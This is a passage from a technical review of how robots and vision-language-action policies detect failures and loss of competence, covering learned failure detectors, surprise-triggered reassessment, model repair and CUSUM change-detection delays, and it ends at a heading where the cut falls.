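| Fold a towel | 24 of 48 | 0.271 | 0.250 |

The constant forecast does slightly better on all three tasks, though it has the advantage of using success rates that nobody would know in advance. Even so, a method that could reliably identify failing runs should beat it, especially on the towel task, where half the runs failed. Huang and colleagues give no failure AUROC for the physical runs, so the evidence that VLAConf can identify individual failures comes from simulation.

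#### Asking for help

An operator wants to know whether a robot's low confidence leads to help at the right time. In 300 simulated runs, Huang and colleagues let a robot briefly hand control to an expert policy when its confidence was low. Success rose from 88.7% without help to 94.7% when 10% of the runs received help, a gain of about 18 successes from 30 helped runs.

However, the researchers chose those runs after the fact. They ranked complete, unassisted trajectories by peak risk score, then gave help to the top 10%. A robot in the middle of a task doesn't yet have the full set of runs to rank, so it would need a threshold fixed in advance. It would then probably get help in some runs outside the top 10% and miss some within it.

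More help didn't bring more success. The success rate was 92.0% when 30% of runs received help and 92.3% when all did. The confidence intervals overlap, so chance may explain the decline, but a handover could also disturb a run that was going well. Asking for help at a fixed time produced 94.0% success, with help in 27.3% of runs. VLAConf's advantage was therefore clearest when few runs received help.

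### Learning from failed runs

A policy built to handle new tasks will often face unfamiliar situations that cause no trouble. The detector in *SAFE* therefore learns from failed runs as well as successful ones. A small network takes the features from the policy's last layer, just before they are converted into actions, and produces a failure score. Features from failed runs tended to occupy the same region even when the tasks were different, which suggested that one detector could work for many tasks.

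In simulation, the researchers tested the detector on tasks from its training and on new ones. Its two versions had an average AUROC of 0.81 to 0.82 on the familiar tasks and 0.77 to 0.78 on the new ones, where the best alternative reached 0.74. Scores based on token probabilities were between 0.48 and 0.56 on familiar tasks, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. This is consistent with the weak results Zollo and Zemel found for such scores.

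These figures use the highest score from the entire run, including the time after the failure had become obvious, so they aren't directly comparable with VLAConf's 0.876 at the halfway point. The researchers marked by hand when each failure occurred or when someone should have intervened, and the detector could sometimes raise an alarm before that moment. It sets its alarm threshold by conformal prediction, which uses past successful runs to limit false alarms.

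The detector adds less than a millisecond per decision. The researchers also tried Sentinel's consistency check on the same policies, sampling ten plans each time, and it averaged an AUROC of about 0.65 on new tasks. Sampling ten plans instead of one made π0, an earlier relative of π0.5, about 1.5 times slower. The check can't be applied to OpenVLA, because that policy plans only one action at a time, so its plans never overlap.

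### Finding the failure within a run

People can easily record whether a run failed, but marking the exact moment of failure in thousands of runs would take far too long. *SAFE* therefore labels every step of a failed run as a failure when training its detector. If a robot picks up a carrot correctly and then misses the bowl at step 40 of 50, the 39 ordinary steps before the miss are labeled as failures too.

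In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) train a detector to find the important steps from the final outcome alone. The training has two parts. The first requires the highest score in a failed run to exceed the highest score in a successful one by a set margin. If the margin is 0.5 and the highest scores are 0.7 and 0.4, the difference is only 0.3, so the penalty is 0.2. This part doesn't specify where in the run the high score should be.

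The second part constrains how the scores change over time. It finds the point in a failed run where the score jumps most sharply, treats it as the start of the failure, and requires the average score to be higher after that point than before it. Park and colleagues found that the estimated starting points closely matched the ones people had marked, and that training with the human marks gave comparable results. These findings ease the concern that the method is circular because the network's own score determines where the failure starts.

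The tests used OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, in two simulated benchmarks and on a real robot arm. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successful runs without an alarm. A detector that always raises an alarm scores only 50%. The method's largest gain over the best earlier detector trained on labelled runs was 11.7 percentage points. The method was 13.1 points more accurate than a vision-language model that watched the robot, and over 2,000 times faster.

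Operators can interpret a score more easily if it stays low until something goes wrong than if it is high throughout a bad run. The moment the score jumps also shows which part of the task caused the trouble.

### When conditions change

All these methods learn from earlier runs, and a change in lighting, objects or wording can make those runs a poor guide. Huang and colleagues tested VLAConf on altered versions of LIBERO. In one, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in only about a third of its runs, and VLAConf's average Brier score was 0.033, compared with 0.175 for averaging over reworded instructions. But they refitted α and β with labelled runs from each altered set of tasks, and a robot that meets new lighting halfway through a job has no such runs. Their results also suggest that, under some changes, a few failing runs still received very high confidence.

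In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) build on the method from *SAFE* to prepare the detector for changed conditions. They add irrelevant objects to the scene or reword the instruction, run the policy again, and use these extra runs to train the detector and set its alarm thresholds. They test it under larger changes, including new objects, clutter and altered starting positions.

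| Test | AUC, *SAFE* | AUC, *SAFECAST* | F1, *SAFE* | F1, *SAFECAST* | F1, alarm on every run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulated | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| π0, real robot | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| π0-FAST, real robot | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

The AUC improved in every test, although the gain for simulated OpenVLA was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Rajaprakash and colleagues measured the area only over the range of false-alarm rates that their thresholds produced, so a detector that raises an alarm on every run scores 0 instead of the usual 0.5. A value of 0.38 therefore doesn't mean the detector was worse than guessing, and none of the values can be compared with VLAConf's 0.876. Some of the improvement may come from thresholds that cover a wider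 range of false-alarm rates rather than from better separation of good and bad runs.

F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures detected. For π0 on the real robot, the extra training raised F1 from 0.41 to 0.54, but an alarm on every run would have scored 0.73 because more than half the runs failed. A constant alarm can therefore score well on F1, just as a constant forecast can score well on calibration error, but neither would help an operator decide which run needs attention.

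The choice of extra runs also matters. When Rajaprakash and colleagues pooled runs with a wider range of changes, including different lighting and tabletop textures, detection was generally worse than when they used only added objects and reworded instructions. Adding more variety to the training data therefore won't necessarily cover unknown conditions.

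## Whether a surprise shows that competence has changed

Conlon and colleagues treat a low model quality assessment (MQA) as a sign that competence may have changed, and rely on new rollouts to find out how. Their method gives the right answer if three things are true:

1. A change that affects the outcome also makes the robot's observations surprising.
2. When observations are surprising, the cause is usually a change that affects the outcome.
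3. At the moment of reassessment, the world model is accurate enough to show whether success has become more or less likely.

Any one of these can fail while the other two hold.

### Changes that cause no surprise

Silent degradation is a loss of competence that doesn't show in the monitored variables. Suppose a robot has a 40-minute drive ahead and a battery that normally lasts 60 minutes. As the robot sets off, a battery cell fails, leaving only 30 minutes of charge. The robot keeps to its route and schedule for half an hour, so a surprise index based on its position stays in the normal range. Its self-confidence also stays high until it stops with a quarter of the drive left.

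Conlon and colleagues monitored only the robot's position in their 2024 experiments, but position alone would not reveal the failed cell. They call the choice of variables critical and advise designers to include any variable that they expect a change in competence to affect. Battery charge is an obvious one to add here. After six minutes, the model predicts a charge of 90%, but the actual charge is 80%. If the prediction has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the index is about 0.046. This is below a threshold of 0.05, so it triggers a reassessment 24 minutes before the battery runs out.

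Choosing better variables helps only with problems that the designer foresaw and the robot can measure. Some battery gauges calculate the charge from the current drawn and the battery's rated capacity, and such a gauge would still read 90%. The robot can't observe a locked door at the far end of the route until it gets there. Assumption checkers can cover parts of the robot that its position doesn't reveal, but only if a designer thinks of them. Adding variables also increases the number of false triggers.

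### Surprises that leave the outcome unchanged

A robot that steers around a cleaning cart may end up a metre to the side of its predicted path. If the standard deviation is 0.4 m, the index is about 0.01, which counts as very surprising. But if the detour adds two seconds and the robot had ten to spare, its competence has hardly changed. A robot that is a metre ahead of schedule gets the same index as one that is a metre behind, although it is now more likely to arrive on time.

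When real changes in competence are rare, most triggers will be false, even if every change sets one off. Suppose competence changes at one check in 1,000, and 5% of the other checks fall below the threshold by chance. In 1,000 checks, the robot would get one true trigger and about 50 false ones, so only about 2% of its triggers would follow a real change. If each trigger starts a new set of rollouts, the false ones mainly waste computing time, because the new forecast will be close to the old one. False triggers do more harm in systems that treat the trigger itself as a sign of failure.

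In *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering*, Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026) measured how much harmless surprises affect an anomaly detector. The detector compares camera images with recordings of an expert doing the task, so it can count a person walking past in the background as an anomaly. The researchers scored it first on finding anomalies and then on finding failures, with harmless anomalies counted as normal. On a soldering task, the share of normal observations it correctly left unflagged was 23 percentage points lower under the second scoring.

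They then added a vision-language model as a filter. It receives the current image, the matching moment from the expert's recording and a map of the unusual region, and judges whether the anomaly could make the task fail. With the filter, the system detected 85.8% of failures and correctly ignored 74.8% of the other observations, but the filter dismissed a few real failures.

Another approach is to require a second sign of trouble. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, raise an alarm only when a learned policy's observations are unfamiliar and its planned actions are uncertain, with both scores added up over a short period. Unfamiliarity alone isn't enough because the policy can often cope with a new scene. In five simulated and real environments, this method predicted failures more accurately and earlier than the alternatives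 they tested. But because it requires uncertain actions, it would miss a policy that was confidently wrong.

A robot with a deadline can also monitor a predicted outcome, such as its arrival time, alongside its position. A simple estimate adds the time elapsed to the remaining distance divided by the planned speed. The detour around the cart changes this estimate by only two seconds, so the robot can skip the full reassessment. In 2023, Conlon and colleagues raised the related objection that health monitors detect degradation without showing whether it affects the outcome. But the arrival estimate would still miss the failed battery cell, because it doesn't include the battery.

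### Reassessing with an unrepaired model

Even a trigger that fires for the right reason can lead to a wrong forecast. Suppose a robot has 60 seconds to travel 25 m and normally drives at 0.5 m per second, so it predicts a 50-second drive. Loose gravel covers the whole route and halves the robot's speed, so the drive will take 100 seconds, but the robot can't sense gravel and its world model doesn't include any.

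With the same prediction spread and threshold as in the earlier gravel example, the robot reassesses about every 8 seconds. Each new forecast assumes normal speed from then on:

| Time of forecast | Distance covered | Predicted finish | Actual finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 m | 50 s | 100 s |
| 8 s | 2 m | 54 s | 100 s |
| 16 s | 4 m | 58 s | 100 s |
| 24 s | 6 m | 62 s | 100 s |

The first trigger comes after 8 seconds, but the forecast made at 24 seconds is the first to show that the robot will be late. In between, the operator may be falsely reassured, because the surprise index returns to normal after each reassessment and the forecasts at 8 and 16 seconds still put the arrival within the 60-second limit.

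Conlon and colleagues did not test this situation, because in their test of the full algorithm the robot could sense the difficult ground and add it to its world model.

Monitoring the predicted outcome would help here. The predicted finish time after *t* seconds on the gravel is 50 + 0.5*t*, so it gets half a second later every second. If this continues, the robot will arrive when 50 + 0.5*t* = *t*, which correctly gives 100 seconds. The robot can calculate this without identifying the gravel, but it has to assume that the slow ground continues. If the gravel ended after 10 seconds, the robot would finish in 55 seconds, and a warning based on the trend would be wrong. The robot needs a model of where the gravel is to tell the two cases apart.

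Repairing the model is difficult because a mismatch doesn't show what caused it. *Planning and Execution using Inaccurate Models with Provable Guarantees* (2020) gives two examples: a robot that slips on ice missing from its model, and an arm that gets stuck because its model has the wrong mass for an object. The usual remedy is to correct the model and plan again, but that can require knowing which part of the model is wrong, and learning the true behavior may take an impractical number of attempts. *Experience-based Refinement of Task Planning Knowledge in Autonomous Robots* (2025) similarly argues that a new plan may not solve the problem if the robot's stored knowledge of what its actions require and achieve is wrong.

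The 2020 paper's own method, CMAX, leaves the model unchanged. It penalizes any action whose result didn't match the prediction, so the planner looks for a route that avoids that action. The follow-up paper *CMAX++* (2020) points out that this fails when every route to the goal crosses badly modeled ground, as in the gravel example. CMAX++ therefore also uses experience from earlier attempts, so the robot can plan through such ground.

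A robot can also keep track of where its model has been wrong. *DreamLedger* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) records each prediction that a robot's planner relies on and later checks it against what happened. It groups the results by operating condition, region and how far ahead the prediction extended. If similar predictions have often been wrong, the robot takes another look or relies on a shorter prediction. In a manipulation test, the share of used predictions that turned out wrong was 4.8 percentage points lower than when the robot rejected the same number of predictions at random (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 8.7).

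The same record could support self-confidence reports. A robot whose recent arrival forecasts had all been too early could tell the operator that its new forecast was unreliable. But the record doesn't correct the forecast, and it takes time to build up. The system uses a group's success rate only once that group has at least 25 results, and relies on broader groups until then. A robot encountering gravel for the first time would have no record of its forecasts on gravel.

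### EMPIRIC: checking results and rewriting the simulator

*EMPIRIC* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks outcomes and can also repair its physics simulator. A language model controls a robot arm, and the simulator initially lacks some of the effects the arm will meet, such as glue setting or wind from a fan. The language model learns these effects by experiment and adds them to the simulator as code. The system also keeps a range of plausible values for unknown quantities, such as wind strength.

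For each skill in a plan, such as lifting a block, the system does the following:

1. The language model writes down the expected result as a test, for example that two glued blocks are still attached.
2. After the skill, the system applies the test to 16 plausible versions of the present situation, which allow for sensor noise and unknown quantities.
3. If the result holds in fewer than half of them, the robot normally stops.
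4. The language model then decides whether to change the plan, collect more data, re-estimate the unknown quantities or rewrite the simulator code.

The test checks only the result the plan needs, so an odd but harmless movement along the way doesn't stop the robot. To find out what to repair, the language model can replay the recorded actions in the simulator with different values. If some set of values reproduces what happened, the model only has to correct the values. If none does, the simulator is probably missing an effect. For example, two glued blocks may come apart in one lift and hold together in another, although they looked the same beforehand. The language model can explain this by adding a hidden timer for how long the blocks have been touching.

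Liang and colleagues tested EMPIRIC in five simulated settings, with five runs in each. It solved every task in all 25 runs. Three alternatives based on the same language model did so in 14 to 16 runs. EMPIRIC succeeded in 20 runs without the built-in tool for estimating unknown quantities, and in 21 without support for handling uncertainty.

In one setting, all five failures of these reduced versions happened when a balloon hit the ceiling and burst. In one run, the version without uncertainty support relied on a simulation that predicted 15 mm of clearance, although the simulation's earlier predictions had been off by more than that. The full system used its past errors to reject a release with a small margin. The comparison didn't include a version without the checks after each skill, so it doesn't show how much those checks contributed.

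EMPIRIC also computes a measure very close to self-confidence. Before carrying out a plan, it simulates the plan from each of the 16 versions of the situation and counts the successes. If 12 simulations succeed, the estimated probability of success is 0.75, with a standard error of about 0.11. The estimate tends to be too high if the language model has adjusted the plan using the same 16 versions. Liang and colleagues did not test whether plans with an estimate of 0.75 succeed about three times in four.

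A more basic problem is that all 16 simulations use the same program, so if it lacks an important effect, they can all give the same wrong answer. The researchers acknowledge that a good fit to past data can't show that the program has the right mechanism. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) likewise says that how a robot can recognize when its model leaves out something important is an open problem.

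In a test on a real robot, EMPIRIC observed the effect of two gusts from a fan and then predicted that a domino would slide 10.1 ± 2.3 cm. It slid 9.9 cm. This was a single run, but it shows that a repaired model can make a good forecast for an arrangement the robot hasn't tried. The repairs take time. The median simulated run lasted 107 minutes, so a robot with a one-minute deadline could not use the method in its present form.

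### Deciding whether an event matters

Vijayakumar, Ojha and colleagues (2026), in *Deciding If, When, and Where to Replan for Robust Manipulation*, start from a different kind of surprise, in which a robot finds an object that it didn't know about. Their simulated arm puts away groceries and mugs in a kitchen, or cooks and serves meat at a grill, and some objects are hidden at first. The robot asks its planner for a correction only if the remaining plan doesn't already deal with the object and one of these is true:

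- the task requires something of the object that the robot hasn't done yet,
- the object is irrelevant to the task but blocks a place that the plan needs.

A phone lying where a mug has to go calls for a correction, but a phone elsewhere or a mug already in the right container does not. When a correction is needed, the robot continues with unaffected actions while a vision-language model works out the extra steps and where to insert them.

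The system completed 92.1% of 140 simulated trials, compared with 45.0% for the best alternative. The researchers also tested a version that replanned whenever any new object appeared. In the kitchen, this raised the average number of calls to the planner from 4.2 to 5.5 without changing the success rate of 95%. At the grill, success fell from 86.7% to 76.7%, a difference of three trials in 30 that may be due to chance. The evidence that filtering reduces replanning is therefore stronger than the evidence that it prevents failures.

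The vision-language model was less reliable at judging whether a correction was urgent. Its first answer was right for only 58.8% of objects, although many trials still succeeded because of later checks and retries.

After a surprise trigger, the robot could apply a similar filter before running new rollouts to reassess its competence. It would check whether the event adds a requirement or blocks a remaining step. But a robot can need a new plan without losing competence. When the number of hidden groceries rose from one to three, the success rate stayed between 90% and 100%, but the average trial took 580 seconds instead of 480. With no time limit, the robot was about as competent as before, but a limit of 500 seconds would probably have made it much less so.

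The rule also covers only objects the robot has seen. A worn gripper or a failing battery neither adds a requirement nor blocks a placement, so the filter would leave the old estimate unchanged. A designer who used the filter for self-confidence would still need other checks of the robot's condition.

### Why good news matters

Conlon and colleagues point out that unplanned events can make a mission easier as well as harder, and that a robot more capable than predicted may be able to work with more autonomy. If an operator hears only about losses of competence, the reports give reasons to take control but never to give it back. Suppose an operator takes over because debris blocks the route, and the route clears two minutes later. Without a report of the improvement, the operator may keep driving for another twenty minutes.

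A position-based trigger can miss a recovery just as it misses silent degradation. Once a robot has added a wall to its world model, its new rollouts predict that it will stay in front of the wall. If someone then removes the wall, the robot is still where the model predicts, so nothing triggers a reassessment. To notice the change, the robot has to monitor its camera images or reassess from time to time while it waits. In the Jackal demonstration, the new forecast came only after the operator had handed back control, so it couldn't help the operator decide when to hand it back.

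*Calibrating World Action Models* (2026) describes a system in which an agent based on GPT-6-Astra takes over from a learned controller when the controller's estimated probability of success is low. The controller resumes control once the estimate recovers. Each estimate takes 1.6 milliseconds on a data-center processor, so the system can update it often.

A normal surprise index does not always mean that the robot is performing well. On the gravel, the index returned to normal after every reassessment while the robot was still running late. An operator deciding whether to hand back control should therefore look for a good forecast and then watch whether the robot keeps to it over the next stretch of driving.

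## How quickly a loss of competence can be detected and reported

Four delays separate a loss of competence from the operator's response. The loss has to affect something the robot monitors, that effect has to trigger a reassessment, the reassessment has to finish, and the operator has to notice the report and act on it. The first two together are the detection delay.

If someone puts a box directly in front of a robot driving at 0.5 m per second, the robot stops, but its stored predictions continue along the route. With the 1 m prediction spread and the 0.05 threshold from the Jackal work, the trigger fires once the robot is almost 2 m behind its predicted position, which takes about 4 seconds at one check per second. Conlon and colleagues measured reassessments that took 46 seconds on average. They do not report how long their operator took to respond, so the last figure below is an assumption.

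| Wait | Time |
|---|---|
| The box affects the robot's position | 0 s |
| The trigger fires | 4 s |
| The reassessment finishes | 46 s |
| The operator notices and takes control | 5 s |
| Total | 55 s |

The reassessment accounts for 84% of the total. A trigger that fired within a second of the box appearing would save only about 3 seconds.

The 46-second figure comes from simulation experiments, and the real Jackal probably reassessed faster. In the demonstration, two 46-second reassessments would have left only 8 of the 100 seconds for driving, but the robot was still very confident of meeting the time limit after the second one.

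The wait gets longer if the first new forecast is wrong. In the gravel example, the robot doesn't predict a late arrival until its third reassessment, after 24 seconds of driving. If it stops for 46 seconds for each reassessment, the operator gets that forecast 162 seconds after the start, long past the 60-second deadline.

Other delays can also make up most of the total time. A failed battery cell can go unnoticed for half an hour if the robot monitors only its position, and no trigger rule can shorten that delay. An operator busy elsewhere might need a minute to respond, as Roehr and Shi assumed in their simulation. If a change shifts the observations only slightly, the trigger can take minutes to fire.

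### Detecting a small change

Statisticians study this last problem as quickest change detection. Observations arrive one at a time, and at some unknown moment their distribution changes. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) describes the usual goal as minimizing the average detection delay while keeping the average time to a false alarm above a chosen level.

The simplest rule compares each new observation with a threshold and ignores the earlier ones. A surprise index for a single moment works this way. In 1954, the statistician E. S. Page proposed adding up the evidence instead, in a method now known as the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. It needs two distributions, f₀ for normal observations and f₁ for observations after the change. The evidence from an observation x is its log-likelihood ratio,

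ℓ(x) = log[f₁(x) / f₀(x)],

which is positive when x fits the changed distribution better. The running total is

Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + ℓ(xₙ)), starting from W₀ = 0,

and the trigger fires when Wₙ reaches a threshold b. Because the total can't go below zero, a long good record doesn't cancel out new evidence of trouble.

Let x be a robot's prediction error divided by its predicted standard deviation. Normally x averages 0, and after the change it averages m. For normal distributions, ℓ(x) = mx − m²/2. If m is 1, each check adds x − 0.5 to the total. If the values of x are 0.2, −0.6, 1.4, 0.8 and 1.3, the totals are 0, 0, 0.9, 1.2 and 2.0. None of these errors would be unusual alone, but each of the last three raises the total.

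### The delay formula

Before the change, ℓ(x) averages −m²/2, so the total keeps falling back to zero. After the change, x averages m, so ℓ(x) averages m²/2. This average gain is the Kullback-Leibler divergence D(f₁‖f₀), a measure of how different the two distributions are. A total that starts at zero and gains D per observation needs about b/D observations to reach the threshold b.

The threshold depends on how many false alarms the designer will accept. Without a change, the chance that the total climbs from zero to b before falling back is at most e^(−b). As *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) shows, the average time to a false alarm is therefore at least e^b observations. To get an average of γ observations between false alarms, a designer can set b to log γ, using the natural logarithm. The delay is then approximately

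log γ / D(f₁‖f₀).

Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, call this a first-order result. The ratio of the true delay to the delay the formula gives approaches 1 as false alarms become very rare.

For one false alarm per 10,000 observations, log γ is 9.21. A shift of one standard deviation has a divergence of 0.5, so the formula gives about 18 observations. A shift of two standard deviations has a divergence of 2, which gives about 5.

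A rule that tests each observation separately, and only for errors in one direction, needs a threshold of 3.72 standard deviations to have the same false-alarm rate. After a shift of one standard deviation, each observation has a 0.0033 probability of exceeding that threshold, so detection takes about 305 observations on average.

The formula overstates the delay of CUSUM because a threshold of 9.21 is stricter than necessary. David Siegmund's approximation, which *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of the CUSUM chart* (2024) uses for its simplicity, is more accurate. It puts the average number of observations before an alarm at

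(e^(−2Δh) + 2Δh − 1) / (2Δ²).

Here Δ is the true shift minus m/2, and h is b/m plus 1.166. With m = 1 and no change, Δ is −0.5, and a threshold of about 7.35 gives 10,000 observations between false alarms. With a shift of one standard deviation, Δ is 0.5, and the delay at the same threshold is about 15 observations.

| Shift, in standard deviations | CUSUM, first-order formula | CUSUM, Siegmund's approximation | Single-observation threshold |
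|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 74 | 49 | 1,550 |
| 1 | 18 | 15 | 305 |
| 2 | 5 | 4.5 | 23 |

In *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky (2009) solved the equations for the first two rows numerically and got 48.6 and 14.8 observations, very close to Siegmund's approximation.

Suppose a robot drives at 0.5 m per second and uses its latest position to predict where it will be one second later, with errors that have a standard deviation of 5 cm. A worn wheel then slows it by 10%, so at every check it is 5 cm short of the predicted position, a shift of one standard deviation. CUSUM detects this after about 15 seconds, when the robot is 1.5 seconds behind schedule. The single-observation threshold takes about five minutes, by which time the robot is half a minute behind.

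The Jackal's trigger would fall between these two. Small losses add up, moving the robot further from its predicted trajectory. With a prediction spread of 1 m, the slow robot would cross the 0.05 threshold after about 39 seconds.

CUSUM has little advantage when a change is large and sudden. The single-observation threshold detects a shift of four standard deviations in fewer than two checks on average. Xie and colleagues note that this kind of rule gives the best chance of an alarm at the moment of the change. The threshold is good enough for a sudden failure such as a robot driving into a wall.

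### Why false alarms cost little delay

The mathematician Gary Lorden developed much of the theory of change detection in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution* (1971). According to *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024), much of his early work on the problem came from collaborations with researchers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

Lorden judged a rule by its average delay when the change comes at the least favorable moment, after the least favorable earlier observations. For CUSUM, this worst case is a change that arrives when the total is at zero. Lorden proved that CUSUM is close to optimal by this measure when false alarms are rare, and Moustakides proved in 1986 that it is exactly optimal. Therefore, no other rule with the same false-alarm rate can have a worst-case average delay shorter than the 15 observations in the table for that shift.

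Using the earlier observations at all matters more than which good rule is chosen. Moustakides and colleagues compared CUSUM with the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure, which also accumulates evidence but sums over all possible starting times for the change instead of picking the most likely one. For a shift of one standard deviation, the worst-case delay was 15.7 observations with Shiryaev-Roberts and 14.8 with CUSUM. When the change came long after monitoring began, Shiryaev-Roberts was slightly faster, with a delay of 14.2 observations compared with 14.3.

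CUSUM's delay grows with the logarithm of γ, so reducing false alarms adds little delay. Going from one false alarm per 10,000 observations to one per 100,000 adds about 5 observations to CUSUM's delay for a shift of one standard deviation. The single-observation rule's delay increases from 305 observations to about 1,830.

The false alarm rate matters when a robot is slow to reassess its competence. If the robot's predictions have the correct spread, a surprise threshold of 0.05 on one variable causes a false alarm every 20 checks on average. At one check per second, a robot that pauses for 46 seconds after each false alarm would spend about 70% of its time paused. With CUSUM set to one false alarm per 10,000 checks, it would lose 46 seconds about every 2 hours and 47 minutes.

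### What the formula assumes

The calculations assume observations are independent. A robot that starts 20 cm off its line and stays there violates this assumption. If its predicted positions have a standard deviation of 20 cm, each check adds about 0.5 to the total, and CUSUM raises an alarm after about 15 checks, although nothing has changed since the start. Using errors from one-step predictions, as a Kalman filter does, removes much of this problem.

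Dependence between readings also limits what a robot can gain by checking more often. A surprise check on the Jackal's predictions takes 3 milliseconds, so the robot could make many checks per second. But if its wheels slip for a second at a time, ten readings from that second contain little more information than one. Checking more often would then increase the number of readings needed to detect a loss of competence, and might hardly reduce the time it takes.

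The second assumption is that the designer knows the size of the shift. If CUSUM is tuned for a shift of one standard deviation but the true shift is two, Siegmund's approximation gives a delay of 5.5 observations, compared with 4.5 for a CUSUM tuned to the true shift. If the true shift is only a quarter of a standard deviation, the delay is about 520 observations instead of about 150. It is therefore safer to tune the rule to the smallest shift that could change the outcome of the task.

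The basic CUSUM also detects shifts in only one direction. To detect a robot speeding up as well as slowing down, a designer needs a second total with the sign of the error reversed. Using two totals roughly doubles the rate of false alarms. Raising both thresholds by log 2, or about 0.7, brings the rate back down but adds one or two observations to the delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation.

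These delays are averages, and the delay in a single run can be much longer or shorter. They also exclude any time before the change affects the observations.

### Accumulated surprise in a model of drivers

*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) uses a related design to simulate a driver who always has a plan for the next few seconds. At each time step, the model predicts what the other vehicle might do, computes a surprise signal for the current plan, and adds it to a running total. The model extends the plan one step at a time until the total reaches a threshold, then samples a set of completely new plans and picks the best one it finds.

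Like the event-triggered robot, the driver model uses a running check to decide when to start a larger computation. The robot's surprise index also reacts when things go better than expected, whereas the driver model's signal grows when the current plan is likely to lead to outcomes the driver wants to avoid, such as a crash. A robot with a signal like the driver model's would react less to harmless surprises, but it would need a quick estimate of the outcome at every step and another check to detect improvements in its competence.

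The model also breaks the driver's response time into parts. It assumes that people can't perceive very slow changes in the apparent size of the car ahead. In one simulation at 15 m per second, the driver took 0.6 seconds to perceive that the car ahead was braking, before the model had accumulated any evidence from it. Moving a foot between the pedals adds another 0.2 seconds.

The researchers adjusted the model by hand to match human behavior when a leading car brakes and when an oncoming car crosses into the driver's lane. They then tested it with the same settings on a third situation, in which a car fails to yield at an intersection, and they report another close match. This supports accumulated surprise as a description of how people react, but it doesn't show that it is the fastest rule for a robot, because the researchers chose the settings to reproduce human delays. The simulated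 driver is also watching the road from the start, whereas a robot's operator may first have to look up from other work.

### Comparing alarms with the start of a failure

Detectors built for vision-language-action policies don't have to wait for rollouts. A detector like the one in *SAFE* scores each action before the robot carries it out, so the trigger causes most of the delay before the operator responds. To measure that delay, researchers need to know when each failure began.

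In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) went through 500 simulated runs for each of three policies frame by frame and marked when the robot first clearly deviated from its task, for example by missing an object or standing idle. They also marked any recovery, so a successful run could still contain a period of failure. These labels suit reassessment during a task because a robot can lose and regain competence within one run.

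To train a detector with only a few marked runs, they use two stages:

1. The detector learns from rough scores based on the robot's planned actions. The scores are high when successive plans disagree or when the movements are unusually large.
2. People mark the failures in the runs about which the detector is least certain, and the detector learns from those marks. For each policy, this came to at most about two dozen runs.

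On new tasks, the first stage alone had an AUROC of 0.31 for π0, worse than guessing. One likely reason is that π0 often fails by repeating almost the same grasp, which makes its plans look consistent. Adding the marked runs raised the AUROC to 0.905 when the researchers chose the runs by uncertainty, and to 0.783 when they chose them at random.

These AUROC values measure how often a single moment during a failure gets a higher score than a normal moment. The table shows results on tasks the detectors hadn't seen in training, and uses the better of *FailureSpot*'s two versions for each policy.

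| Policy | *FailureSpot* | Best earlier detector |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | 0.905 | 0.766 (*SAFE*) |
| π0-FAST | 0.858 | 0.839 (plan consistency) |
| OpenVLA | 0.665 | 0.677 (*SAFE*) |

The improvement is large for π0 and small for π0-FAST, but the older detector did slightly better on OpenVLA. Ma and colleagues suggest that OpenVLA is harder because it has no overlapping plans to compare.

A detector can have a high AUROC and still be slow to detect failures. In a failed run, every moment after the failure starts counts as a failure, including the end, when the robot may have been stuck for a long time. A detector that reacts late still gets credit for every moment after it reacts.

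Ma and colleagues compared the average time of the alarm in failed runs with the average marked start of the failure. At the threshold with the highest accuracy, the average alarm came before the average start, so an operator might be able to step in before the robot has visibly gone wrong. They plotted the times as a share of the run and gave no lead time in seconds.

However, averages can hide late alarms. Suppose two failures start at step 35, and the alarms come at steps 10 and 50. The average alarm comes at step 30, five steps before the failures start, but one alarm is 15 steps late and the other is so early that it may have been a false alarm in a run that happened to fail later. The researchers also identified the most accurate threshold from the test results, which a team using the detector on new tasks couldn't do. A stronger test would fix the false-alarm rate in advance and report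 how the delay varies from run to run, as in quickest change detection. It would also need a real robot, since all these runs were simulated.

### Shortening the wait

For a robot like the Jackal, speeding up the rollouts would save the most time. If the ten simulated rollouts run one after another, each takes about 4.6 seconds, and running them in parallel on ten processors could cut the reassessment to about 5 seconds. Using only five rollouts would halve the time, but if 60% of rollouts succeed on average, the standard error of the estimated success rate would rise from 15 to 22 percentage points. Conlon and colleagues mention approximating the world model or sampling it selectively, but leave open whether those techniques would work on real robots in changing conditions.

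The robot could also stop simulating once the answer is clear. Bartroff and Tartakovsky describe a test by Abraham Wald that does this when choosing between two hypotheses. On average, it needs the fewest samples of any test with the same error rates. Suppose the operator wants to know whether the chance of success is still about 0.9 or has dropped to 0.3. If the robot starts from even odds, each failed rollout multiplies the odds of a drop by 7 (0.7/0.1), and each successful one divides them by 3 (0.9/0.3). If it stops when the odds reach 19 to 1 either way, the probability of each kind of error is at most about 5%.

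When the robot is in front of a wall, every rollout fails, and after two failures the odds are 49 to 1 in favor of the lower success rate. The robot could then warn its operator after about 9 seconds instead of 46. If the surprise was harmless and every rollout succeeds, it could stop after three rollouts, or about 14 seconds. This test only chooses between two success rates, so a robot that also reports how early or late it will finish would have to run the remaining rollouts afterward.

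#### Warning the operator early

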